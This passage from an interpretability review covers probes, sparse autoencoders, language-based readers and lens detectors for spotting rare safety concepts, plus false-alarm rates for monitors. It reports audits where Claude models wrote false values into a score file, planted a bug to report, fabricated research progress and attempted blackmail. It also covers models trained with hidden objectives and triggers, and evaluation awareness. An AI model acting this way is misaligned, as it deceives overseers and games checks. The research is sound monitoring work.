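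The number of examples a probe needs also depends on how varied the concept is. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for Gemma-3-27B on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive. Each probe detected either high-stakes situations, harmful replies or replies that followed the user's instruction. The median probe made half of its eventual gain with 22 examples for high-stakes situations and 22 for harmful replies, but needed 164 for replies that followed the instruction.

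The difference came mostly from how well one kind of conversation prepared a probe for the others. Within a single kind, such as medical dialogues, half the gain took only about 7 to 17 examples for every concept. Checkervarty suggests estimating the extra cost of a mixed set from the number of kinds, $K$, and the AUROC $T$ of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the rest:

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

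If training on any one kind fully prepares the probe for the others, $T$ and $R$ are both 1. If $T$ is 0.5, the level of guessing, $R$ equals $K$ and each kind needs its own examples. The next table compares this rule with the median results on real conversations.

| Concept | Kinds | $T$ | Estimated $R$ | Measured $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
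| Instruction followed | 6 | 0.59 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The rule was less accurate for individual kinds of conversation, but usually within a factor of two. Someone building a probe for nerve agents could use the rule to check whether a probe trained on examples about synthesis would also detect questions about buying ingredients or dispersing the product. The small totals are somewhat misleading because Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking it on 290 to 1,908 further labelled conversations, which nobody will have for a truly rare concept.

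In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) show how a probe trained on few examples can look better than it is. They trained 55 probes for kinds of harm such as weapons and employment scams, each on 10 harmful prompts and 10 ordinary instructions. The probes' test accuracy averaged 90%, but only 65% on prompts from other datasets. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the words that most strongly triggered the weapons probe included "the", "Halifax" and "Talal". The same three words were among the top triggers for the data-theft probe in a later layer. In nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 probes. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a shared direction for harmfulness, but it could also reflect the difference in style between the harmful prompts and the ordinary instructions, which was much the same for every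 probe.

### Choosing the layer, pooling and training examples

Most developers use a layer somewhere in the middle of the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The best layer depends on the negatives used to choose it. In Balani and Panda's English tests on Qwen, it was layer 13 of 28 when the negatives were unrelated harmless prompts and layer 23 when they were harmless prompts similar to the positives. For Aya, the best layers were 3 and 20 of 32, respectively. A layer that can tell a bomb recipe from a cake recipe may therefore be too early to tell a bomb recipe from a history of bomb disposal. With only a few positives, comparing dozens of layers is also likely to favor one that scored well by chance. It is safer to choose the layer using a better-documented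 concept of the same type, then keep that layer for the rare concept.

Pooling combines the scores or states at all positions into one result. McKenzie and colleagues compared six methods for detecting high-stakes conversations. The best were a plain average, an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens, and attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token. Reading only the last token consistently did poorly. The plain average was best when there were few training examples, probably because it has no weights of its own to learn.

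Averaging over a long conversation is less suitable for detecting a short dangerous passage, since 40 tokens make up only 1% of a 4,000-token conversation. The alternative is to average over a moving window and take the highest result. This did less well in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, where the evidence was often spread over the whole conversation. To detect misuse of Gemini, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that combines such windows with attention pooling.

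The best negatives resemble the positives in everything but the concept. For a nerve-agent probe, they could include pesticide safety sheets, toxicology exam questions and news reports about chemical weapons treaties. If every negative is a recipe or a travel question, the probe can separate the two classes by detecting chemistry in general. Similar negatives don't necessarily make the concept too hard to learn, since Balani and Panda's English probes reached 0.997 with them. The other negatives can come from ordinary traffic, which is usually abundant, as long as the loss gives the few positives enough weight.

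Synthetic positives help, but only up to a point. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam messages from 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at 1% false positives by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number tenfold or more made the probes worse, and some of the generated messages were nearly identical. Checkervarty found that, within a single kind of conversation, probes trained on generated examples levelled off at AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96, whereas real examples brought them to 0.99 or higher.

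Generated examples can also rely too much on particular words, as McKenzie and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes messages. They instead had it invent situations first, then write messages for each in varying tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. For a rare concept, some positive examples should leave out its name, and others should use abbreviations and misspellings. Otherwise, the probe may depend on a single token, which may have a poor embedding.

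Even with these precautions, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic data caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested as a text monitor. In real traffic, where high-stakes cases are rare, a 1% false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms. Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would run improved its average AUROC. With 256 such conversations, keeping the synthetic data in the training set still helped.

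## Sparse features and written descriptions of internal states

Training a probe takes labelled examples, which are scarce for a rare concept, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without labels. It learns to express internal states as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and researchers work out afterwards what each vector, or feature, represents. Newer tools skip the dictionary and have a language model describe the state in sentences.

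### Why common concepts get features first

In the standard form that Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe, an SAE turns a state $h$ into feature activations $f_i$, and these into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$f(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i .$$

Each feature has its own direction $d_i$. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves most features off in any one state. Training minimises

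$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h),$$

where the first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises the use of many features.

The unembedding appears nowhere in these formulas, so a badly placed row can't change which features an SAE learns or when they become active. How often the concept occurs does matter, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show with a simple model. Suppose that concept $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of states. Each time it occurs, the SAE incurs a loss of 1 if it has no feature for the concept and $\lambda$ if it has one. A feature therefore saves

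$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

on average, and the best use of $N$ features is to give them to the $N$ most frequent concepts. A feature for something present in one state in a million saves a thousandth as much as a feature for something present in one state in a thousand.

Some common concepts may also take up many features each. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of features each covered part of the circle. In a simulation where the most common concept behaved similarly, an SAE with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. The effect disappeared for toy shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, and Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real models.

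Rare concepts are also slower to learn. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that the average gradient for a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. Under plain gradient descent, a feature that is active 10,000 times less often takes 10,000 times as long to learn. Under Adam, their simplified analysis gives a slowdown of at least the square root of that ratio, which is 100 in this case.

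### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

They then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below

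$$\frac{1}{\text{number of features that ever become active}} .$$

The largest SAE had about 12 million working features, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a toxin mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working features.

A model may have a concept even if the SAE has no feature for it, because the SAE can express the concept through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be frequent in the model's training text or in the SAE's to get its own feature, because the two datasets were very similar.

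### Autoencoders for a single subject

Keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE's training text can partly separate these explanations. Muhamed and colleagues started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text. They used this text to fine-tune an existing SAE for Gemma-2b with 16,384 features. The specialised SAE reconstructed physics text better than one fine-tuned on general web text, and its features covered more of the rare physics tokens. This suggests that the model already represented some rare concepts that the general SAE missed.

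However, the measure of coverage depends on the unembedding. Muhamed and colleagues projected every feature onto the vocabulary and counted a token as covered if it ranked in the top ten for at least one feature. Both SAEs use the same unembedding, so long unembedding rows alone can't explain the difference in their coverage. But a token's place in a feature's top ten doesn't show that the feature becomes active when the concept occurs.

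Even a specialised SAE favours the most common concepts within its subject. To counter this, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss over a batch of $N$ states with a tilted loss,

$$\tilde L=\frac1t\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{tL_j}\right).$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. If 999 states have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 1.004, but the tilted loss with $t=10$ is 4.31. Training then concentrates on the badly reconstructed state, which may contain a rare concept or just come from garbled text. The tilted SAEs covered more rare tokens, and written explanations of their features predicted activations better. Their features also responded to a broader range of texts, which makes them less precise.

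Muhamed and colleagues removed gender features from a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by gender. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. After the classifier was trained further, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%. Gender is a common concept, so this result provides little evidence about detecting rare ones.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2 models entirely on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance than general SAEs with the same number of features, and they had features for specific conditions such as infectious mononucleosis. Specialised SAEs make sense for exploring a known subject such as toxicology. If only one concept matters, a probe could be trained directly on the seed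 examples.

Vafaii and colleagues instead changed the learning rule so that, under idealised conditions, rare and common features are learned at the same rate. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, their method detected the rarest quarter better than the alternatives. On Gemma-2-2B, the best single feature classified texts with 78.9% accuracy on average over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for a standard SAE trained on the same amount of text. The tasks weren't chosen for rarity, so it is unclear whether the method helps detect rare concepts in real models.

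Rarity does not worsen every fault of SAEs. In feature absorption, a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a general one. A feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "short" because a feature for "short" activates instead. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against this, compared absorption rates for the 26 letters. The rates for Q, J and X were below 10%, no higher than those for common letters such as C and S. But even Q is more common than the name of a nerve agent, so this result may not extend to tokens that rare.

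### Labels from tokens and labels from texts

An SAE's features come without labels. One way to label a feature that takes little compute is to apply the logit lens to its direction $d_i$, as if the direction were a state. The highest-scoring tokens then suggest a label. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* uses the whole distribution of these scores to characterise features. The research group EleutherAI gives a language model the top tokens and texts that activate the feature, and has the model write an explanation.

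When an SAE feature is labeled by its top-ranked tokens, the label depends on the token vectors. Suppose a feature activates at every mention of a particular nerve agent. If the agent's name has a misplaced unembedding row or takes several tokens, the top-ranked tokens may be unrelated to it. Tokens with long unembedding rows can also crowd the list, as they do in any lens. An alarm based on the feature's activation would still work, but someone searching the labels for nerve agents would not find the feature.

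Labels based on activating texts don't depend on the unembedding, but they work poorly for rare concepts. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, a sample of 10 million tokens has about a 1% chance of containing it. In a sample without the concept, its feature would appear to be dead, meaning that it never activates. Labels from texts can also be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

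*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from texts with labels from projected tokens. In one test, a language model used the label to write sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, labels from texts passed 85.6% of the time and labels from projected tokens 71.2%. In another test, a language model used the label to pick which of three sets of texts came from amplifying the feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma-2, labels from projected tokens succeeded 56.5% of the time and labels from texts 49.2%.

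Descriptions of a feature were generally best when they combined the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes, and the tokens whose scores change most when it is amplified. One feature was active mainly on business texts but promoted words about war. Together, these suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activate features thought to be dead. This could help with rare concepts, provided that their tokens have meaningful rows in the unembedding matrix.

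*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inserts a feature's direction into a fine-tuned language model, which then writes an explanation of the feature. This requires neither texts that activate the feature nor a list of tokens. The model can write out a name that takes several tokens, but it still has to link the direction to the right concept.

### Selecting features by their effect on output

Researchers also steer a model by amplifying a feature's direction and observing how the output changes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores based on its top 20 projected tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the rank and probability of those 20 tokens after a neutral prompt.

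Features in early layers of Gemma-2 mostly had high input scores, while features in late layers mostly had high output scores. Few features scored high on both. An early feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". A later feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

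Arad and colleagues report that filtering out features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective, but much of that gain comes from comparing their results with figures from an earlier benchmark. In their own runs on Gemma-2-9B, the strictest filter raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 on the same benchmark.

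A feature with a low output score can still be useful for monitoring, because it can detect a concept in the input without promoting any related word. Faults in the token list also affect both scores. If a feature reliably detects a nerve agent but its list contains only unrelated tokens, its input score will be zero.

### Models that describe states in words

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about internal states inserted into its prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained or which tokens came before the state.

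A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's dictionary with English. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of a state, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the state from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the reconstructor as a copy of the model's earlier layers followed by a learned linear map. Both models start with supervised training on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each state. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbaliser then trains by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for reconstructions closer to the original state.

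These readers still produce tokens through an unembedding, but they can spell out a name over several tokens or paraphrase it, so a single poor row in the unembedding should do less harm than it does in a lens. Rare concepts may still be a problem for NLAs. Because the reward comes from ordinary text, a verbaliser loses little reward if it never learns to name something that occurs once in a million states. This follows from the training objective, but no experiment appears to have measured it.

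Other errors have nothing to do with rarity. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the state, not that each claim in it is true. On a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, descriptions could pass the reconstruction test by conveying the gist. In artificial tests with known answers, the verbaliser and reconstructor consistently developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that the reconstructor relied on. A description that reconstructs the state well may therefore still be wrong when it mentions a nerve agent.

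### Blind spots for everyday words

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can fail to name a very common word. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives clues to a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") but never says it. They trained oracles on states from either the original model or one of these copies, then had the oracles name the secret word from a copy's states. The table shows the results for copies that were trained only on the game and gave helpful clues.

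| Source of the oracle's training states | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle did worst at reading a model when it had been trained on that model's states. This weakness was also specific to the secret word. When a copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

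A linear probe on the oracle's late-layer states identified the secret word far more often than chance, even where the logit lens ranked the word poorly, so the states still contained information about it. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than undoing it in any other range, which suggests that the failure arises as the oracle turns this information into an answer.

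Bersia and Gaintseva do not establish why this happens. A plausible explanation is that traces of the secret word were present throughout the oracle's training states, whatever the correct answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore them. The problem would then be that the traces were too common rather than too rare. An oracle trained on a deployed model could likewise learn to ignore a goal that influences all of that model's states. The evidence covers only five words and one base model, but it is a good reason to compare such an oracle with one trained on an earlier version of the model, and with a probe.

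## Testing whether a reading of a safety concept can be trusted

A word that fits the situation is easy to believe, whichever tool produced it. To check it, researchers need cases with a known answer and controls that would expose a faulty tool. The J-lens is a good place to start because Anthropic has used it in several alignment audits and other researchers have since tested it as a detector.

### Lens readings in alignment audits

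In one audit described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an auditing agent let Claude Opus 4.5 search for whatever interested it, then returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored the results and reported made-up research progress. The J-lens listed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" at positions within the invented results, which suggests that Claude took the results for a prompt injection, an attack hidden in material that a model reads. Someone who saw only Claude's answer might never have thought of this explanation.

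Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar readings. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file, and "manipulation" appeared in the readings as it typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a bug and planted one to report, and "panic" and "fake" appeared before it had written any word about deception. Gurnee and colleagues found these readings by hand and do not report for these cases how often the same words appear during honest work.

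One of their comparisons is much more tightly controlled, because it uses two messages that differ only in the dose. In each, a user reports taking Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. One dose is 1,000 mg, which is standard, and the other is 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. At the same word after the dose, the lens listed "safe" and "maximum" for the small dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the large one. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the lens listed "pain" and "now" for both. Since only the dose changed, the general frequency of "dangerous" cannot explain why it appears in only one reading.

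Gurnee and colleagues also examined models with planted objectives. One had been trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks, and then trained to cheat with reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, "fake", "trick", "secretly" and related words often reached the lens's top ten at the start of the reply, but almost never in a baseline model. The words were already prominent after training on the documents alone, so they may partly reflect the content of those documents rather than an intention to cheat.

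The other model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its top 25 even on unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic questions, and never appeared in the baseline. The logit lens showed neither word. This is good evidence that the training left a trace, but the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out from among "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

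The blackmail experiment also included an intervention, which removed the directions for test-related words. This led to some blackmail attempts and cut the share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test from 71% to 3%. The drop is hard to interpret because the model may need the direction that promotes the word "fake" to write "fake". Removing that direction could therefore keep the word out of the reasoning even if the model still internally represented the scenario as a test. The experiment also compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, so it does not show what removing the same number of unrelated directions would have done.

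In another test, an automated investigator built on Opus 4.6 received six transcripts and 18 claims about the model's internal state, and could request J-lens readings at any position. A judge scored its answers and evidence out of ten. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with an NLA on four transcripts. It did worse with the J-lens on one about reward hacking (4.5 against 10.0) and on one where the model unexpectedly replied in Russian (6.0 against 9.9). Compared with SAE readings, the J-lens did modestly better on four claims and worse on one.

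The accepted answers came from earlier work with NLAs, so the scoring favours NLAs. In the Russian case, the accepted answer was that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker from the start, but the J-lens showed no Russian tokens at the start. Either tool could be wrong. Every investigator had a reading tool, so the scores do not show how much an investigator could have inferred from the transcripts alone.

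On this evidence, the lens is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. A small test on Qwen2.5-7B also suggests this. A J-lens detector for silent hint-following reached an AUROC of 0.746, while a classifier that used only the words in the transcript reached 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance.

### Detectors built from word lists

To turn a lens into a detector, one has to choose which words count. Gurnee and colleagues measured test awareness with two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". If $q_v$ is the lens's probability for token $v$, the score at one layer is

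$$S=\frac12\sum_{v\in A}\log q_v-\frac1{100}\sum_{v\in C}\log q_v=(\bar u_A-\bar u_C)\cdot x ,$$

where $A$ and $C$ are the two sets of words, $\bar u_A$ and $\bar u_C$ are their average unembedding rows, and $x$ is the converted and normalised state. The subtraction cancels any shift common to all rows.

Comparing the test words with the nouns does not cancel the effect of a difference in frequency between the two sets, and Gurnee and colleagues do not report matching the sets for frequency. If that effect added the same amount to every score, it would not change the AUROC. But suppose the test words are rarer than the nouns, and technical writing raises the scores of all rare words by 1 relative to common ones. The test-awareness score would then rise by up to 1 on technical writing that has nothing to do with tests.

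The score passed several checks. An NLA-based method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as showing unspoken test awareness, and the score separated these from a sample of the rest with an AUROC of 0.853. When the researchers rewrote eleven sets of test prompts to look like real use, the score fell on all eleven, and clearly on eight. It was less convincing as a detector, since only ten of sixteen evaluations had a higher average score than ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

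In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model whose test awareness can be checked on each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classifies the prompt as an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. When they told the model in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset they tried. They then tested whether readers fitted to the original model could predict the symbol from earlier states. The table gives AUROCs for states just before the model began to reason.

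| Prompts | J-lens, two words against 100 nouns | J-lens, longer lists | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 |

The longer lists contrast evaluation words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with deployment words such as "customer" and "production". Donnelly and colleagues do not report matching these lists for frequency either. The lists' score of 0.821 was the best of 22 lens scores on these same prompts, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. The best probe's median was 0.661, below the 0.692 that directions unrelated to evaluation reached at their 95th percentile. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so a high score there need not reflect awareness.

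Token rarity is probably not the main reason for these weak results, because most of the words are common and the probes, which do not use the unembedding, did no better. The readers may have transferred poorly to the retrained model. The symbol may also be an imperfect label, since it correlated with cues that a prompt was a test question but not with signs that the user intended to test the model.

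Their lists also add up the words' probabilities, so rare words have little effect on the total. Suppose a common word has a probability of 0.01 and a rare one 0.00001. If the rare word becomes 100 times as probable, the logarithm of the sum rises by only 0.09, while the average of the two logarithms, as in the two-word score, rises by 2.3. Averaging the logarithms gives rare words more influence, but it also adds noise from poorly trained rows.

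### Words for refusal and words for danger

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) counted how many words from fixed lists appeared among the J-lens's top 100 tokens in every layer, just before the model replied. They compared 313 dangerous requests with 320 harmless ones that sound alarming, which is a good way to check whether a detector merely reacts to frightening words. The table shows the AUROCs for two of their six lists.

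| Model | Refusal and risk ("cannot", "illegal", "unsafe") | Specific dangers ("weapon", "malware", "toxin") |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.526 |

Words for specific dangers worked much worse. On a dangerous request to Qwen3-8B, they filled 7 places in the lists of all layers combined, against 487 for refusal and risk words. Rare or split tokens could be part of the reason, but the list of danger words is also half as long, and the harmless prompts deliberately include alarming words, which should raise their counts too. A model about to refuse is also more likely to output "cannot" than "toxin".

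Prosvirnin and colleagues listed only tokens they had seen in these models' lens readings. A token whose row was so poor that it never reached the top 100 could not enter a list, so the method cannot show which tokens the lens misses because they are rare. They do not report matching the lists for token frequency.

They interpret the low score of the model with refusal removed as a sign that it no longer recognises danger. But a model that no longer prepares refusals should show fewer refusal words even if it still recognises danger. A harmfulness probe on the same states could distinguish these explanations.

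### Planted behaviours without a word list

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, have the model describe itself, which avoids the need to choose words. They find the direction that separates the model's states on its fine-tuning data from those on neutral prompts. Then they train a small set of added weights that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about its behaviour. A judge compares the answers with a description of the planted behaviour, so there is no list of tokens to match for frequency.

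The tests covered seven behaviours and a control model that had none. With five answers to each question, at least one was right for 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for an earlier method that trains one set of weights for many models. But an auditor would not know which of the five to believe, and 29% of all answers named a wrong behaviour, compared with 59% for the earlier method.

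Their best control tests one model throughout training as it learns to reply in French whenever a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Before the model had learned this well, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report, and afterwards more than 50% did. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned, not only on the data used to find the direction. But the condition they give for the behaviour is often made up.

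### An experiment on token rarity

None of these studies measures how much a token's rarity contributes to a missed reading. An easy first test would use synonyms that are single tokens but differ in frequency, such as "fake" and "sham". It would pair passages that express the idea without using either word with similar passages that don't express it, then compare how much each word's score rises. Synonyms also differ in tone, however, so one word may score higher because it suits the passage better.

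Training small models on altered text would remove this ambiguity. An experimenter could take a word that occurs 100,000 times in the training text and replace each occurrence at random with one of four new tokens, A, B, C and D. A would replace 90% of the occurrences, B 9%, C 0.9% and D 0.1%. All four would then have the same meaning and appear in the same kinds of context, and would differ only in frequency, from 90,000 occurrences for A to 100 for D.

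This design has an exact prediction. If $f_i$ is the share of token $i$, a perfectly trained model gives the token a probability of $f_i$ times the probability of the original word in every context. Therefore

$$z_A-z_D=\log\frac{f_A}{f_D}=\log 900\approx 6.8$$

everywhere. D should always score lower than A, but both scores should rise by the same amount when the concept becomes relevant. If A's score rises by 5 and D's by only 2, the missing 3 is the effect of D's rarity.

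To express this as missed cases, one would set each token's threshold so that all tokens have the same false-alarm rate. If a lens then misses 10% of cases with token A and 35% with token D, rarity adds 25 percentage points to the miss rate. A probe trained on the same states would show whether those states contained the information.

Two further conditions would separate the effect of a token's rarity from the effects of factors that usually accompany it. In one, the concept occurs only 100 times, always as a single token. That token is as rare as D, but the concept is now rare too. In the other, some occurrences of the concept are spelled with two common tokens. The models should include some with tied embeddings and some with untied embeddings. They should also be trained with more than one batch size, because Kar's analysis predicts a stronger bias against rare tokens in small batches.

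Researchers have done parts of this. Gong and colleagues split common words into fragments, but did not vary their frequency. Li and colleagues varied how much toxic text a model saw and tested probes, while Kar varied token frequencies and measured output probabilities. Donnelly and colleagues compared a lens and probes on the same labels, using mostly common words. Nobody appears to have published the proposed synonym comparison or the proposed random replacement.

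### Finding the cause of a missed reading

Without such an experiment, an auditor can still narrow down why a lens does not list a concept. The most useful step is to compare the lens with a probe that has worked on similar texts.

| Cause | Lens | Probe on the same states | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the state | Neither the name nor related words rise | No better than chance | Read other layers and positions |
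| Token rare | The name stays low but common synonyms rise | Detects the concept | Check the token's row, and whether the model can repeat the token |
| Name takes several tokens | Only fragments rise, or nothing does | Detects the concept | Use a vector for the whole name |
| Reader under-trained | Lenses fitted to different texts disagree | Works on training examples but not on new ones | Add data, or try another type of reader |

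These patterns are inferred from how the tools work, not from measured diagnostic rates. Causes can occur together. For example, the name of an obscure toxin may be both rare and split into several tokens. A probe that detects a concept shows only that the model's internal state contains information about it. The model may not be using that information, in which case the lens correctly omits the word.

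### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Even a reader that passes all these checks can make a poor monitor if the event is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. Among ten million conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

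$$\frac{90}{90+10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%.$$

Even if better vectors for rare tokens let the monitor catch all 100 cases, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only to 1%. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. Better vectors would still matter to anyone harmed in the ten cases the monitor now misses.

Showing that a monitor is this good takes a lot of data. If it raises no false alarms on $N$ harmless conversations, one can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about $3/N$. Confirming a rate of 9 in a million takes about 330,000 conversations without a false alarm. Catch rates are also uncertain, because positive examples are scarce. Catching 9 of 10 test cases is compatible with a true catch rate from about 56% to nearly 100%.

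A second reader can check the alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, 81 true and 100 false alarms remain, so 45% are correct. This assumes the two readers make unrelated mistakes. A lens and a probe on the same state may both react to an alarming but harmless topic, so a text monitor that follows the whole conversation may be a better second reader.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

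A developer may also want to know how likely a model is to produce a dangerous output. If the true rate is one in a million, 100,000 sampled replies will probably contain no example. The $3/N$ rule then gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate.

For a single token or a fixed phrase, it is better to use the model's own probabilities than to wait for the output to occur. With $N$ prompts $x_i$ from normal traffic, the estimate is

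$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(\text{output}\mid x_i).$$

The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If every prompt gives the phrase a probability of one in a million, a single prompt is enough to find how often the model produces it. This calculation works less well for harmful advice, which can take countless forms.

Importance sampling samples more of the prompts that make a rare output likely, then corrects for having chosen them. If prompts come from a distribution $g$ instead of the normal distribution $\pi$, each result gets the weight $\pi(x)/g(x)$. Suppose chemistry questions are 0.1% of traffic and 1% of them lead to a dangerous answer. About ten of 1,000 sampled chemistry questions will lead to one, so chemistry questions add $0.001\times0.01$, or one in 100,000, to the overall rate. Finding ten such cases in normal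 traffic would take about a million conversations. But the estimate leaves out any type of dangerous prompt that is never sampled.

One can also extrapolate from a score that tends to be high before dangerous outputs. If one conversation in 100 exceeds a score of 4, one in 1,000 exceeds 5 and one in 10,000 exceeds 6, then one in ten million would exceed 9 if the pattern continued. Extrapolating this way assumes that extreme cases are stronger versions of ordinary ones. Kutsyk and Zieliński's French-speaking model violates that assumption because it changes language in response to a trigger absent from normal traffic.

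A poor unembedding row matters differently here than in a lens reading, because the model uses the same row to produce its output. If the row makes a toxin's name improbable, the model really is less likely to write that name. But it may still describe the toxin in more common words, which an estimate based on the name alone would miss.

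## Changing training so that rare tokens are better represented

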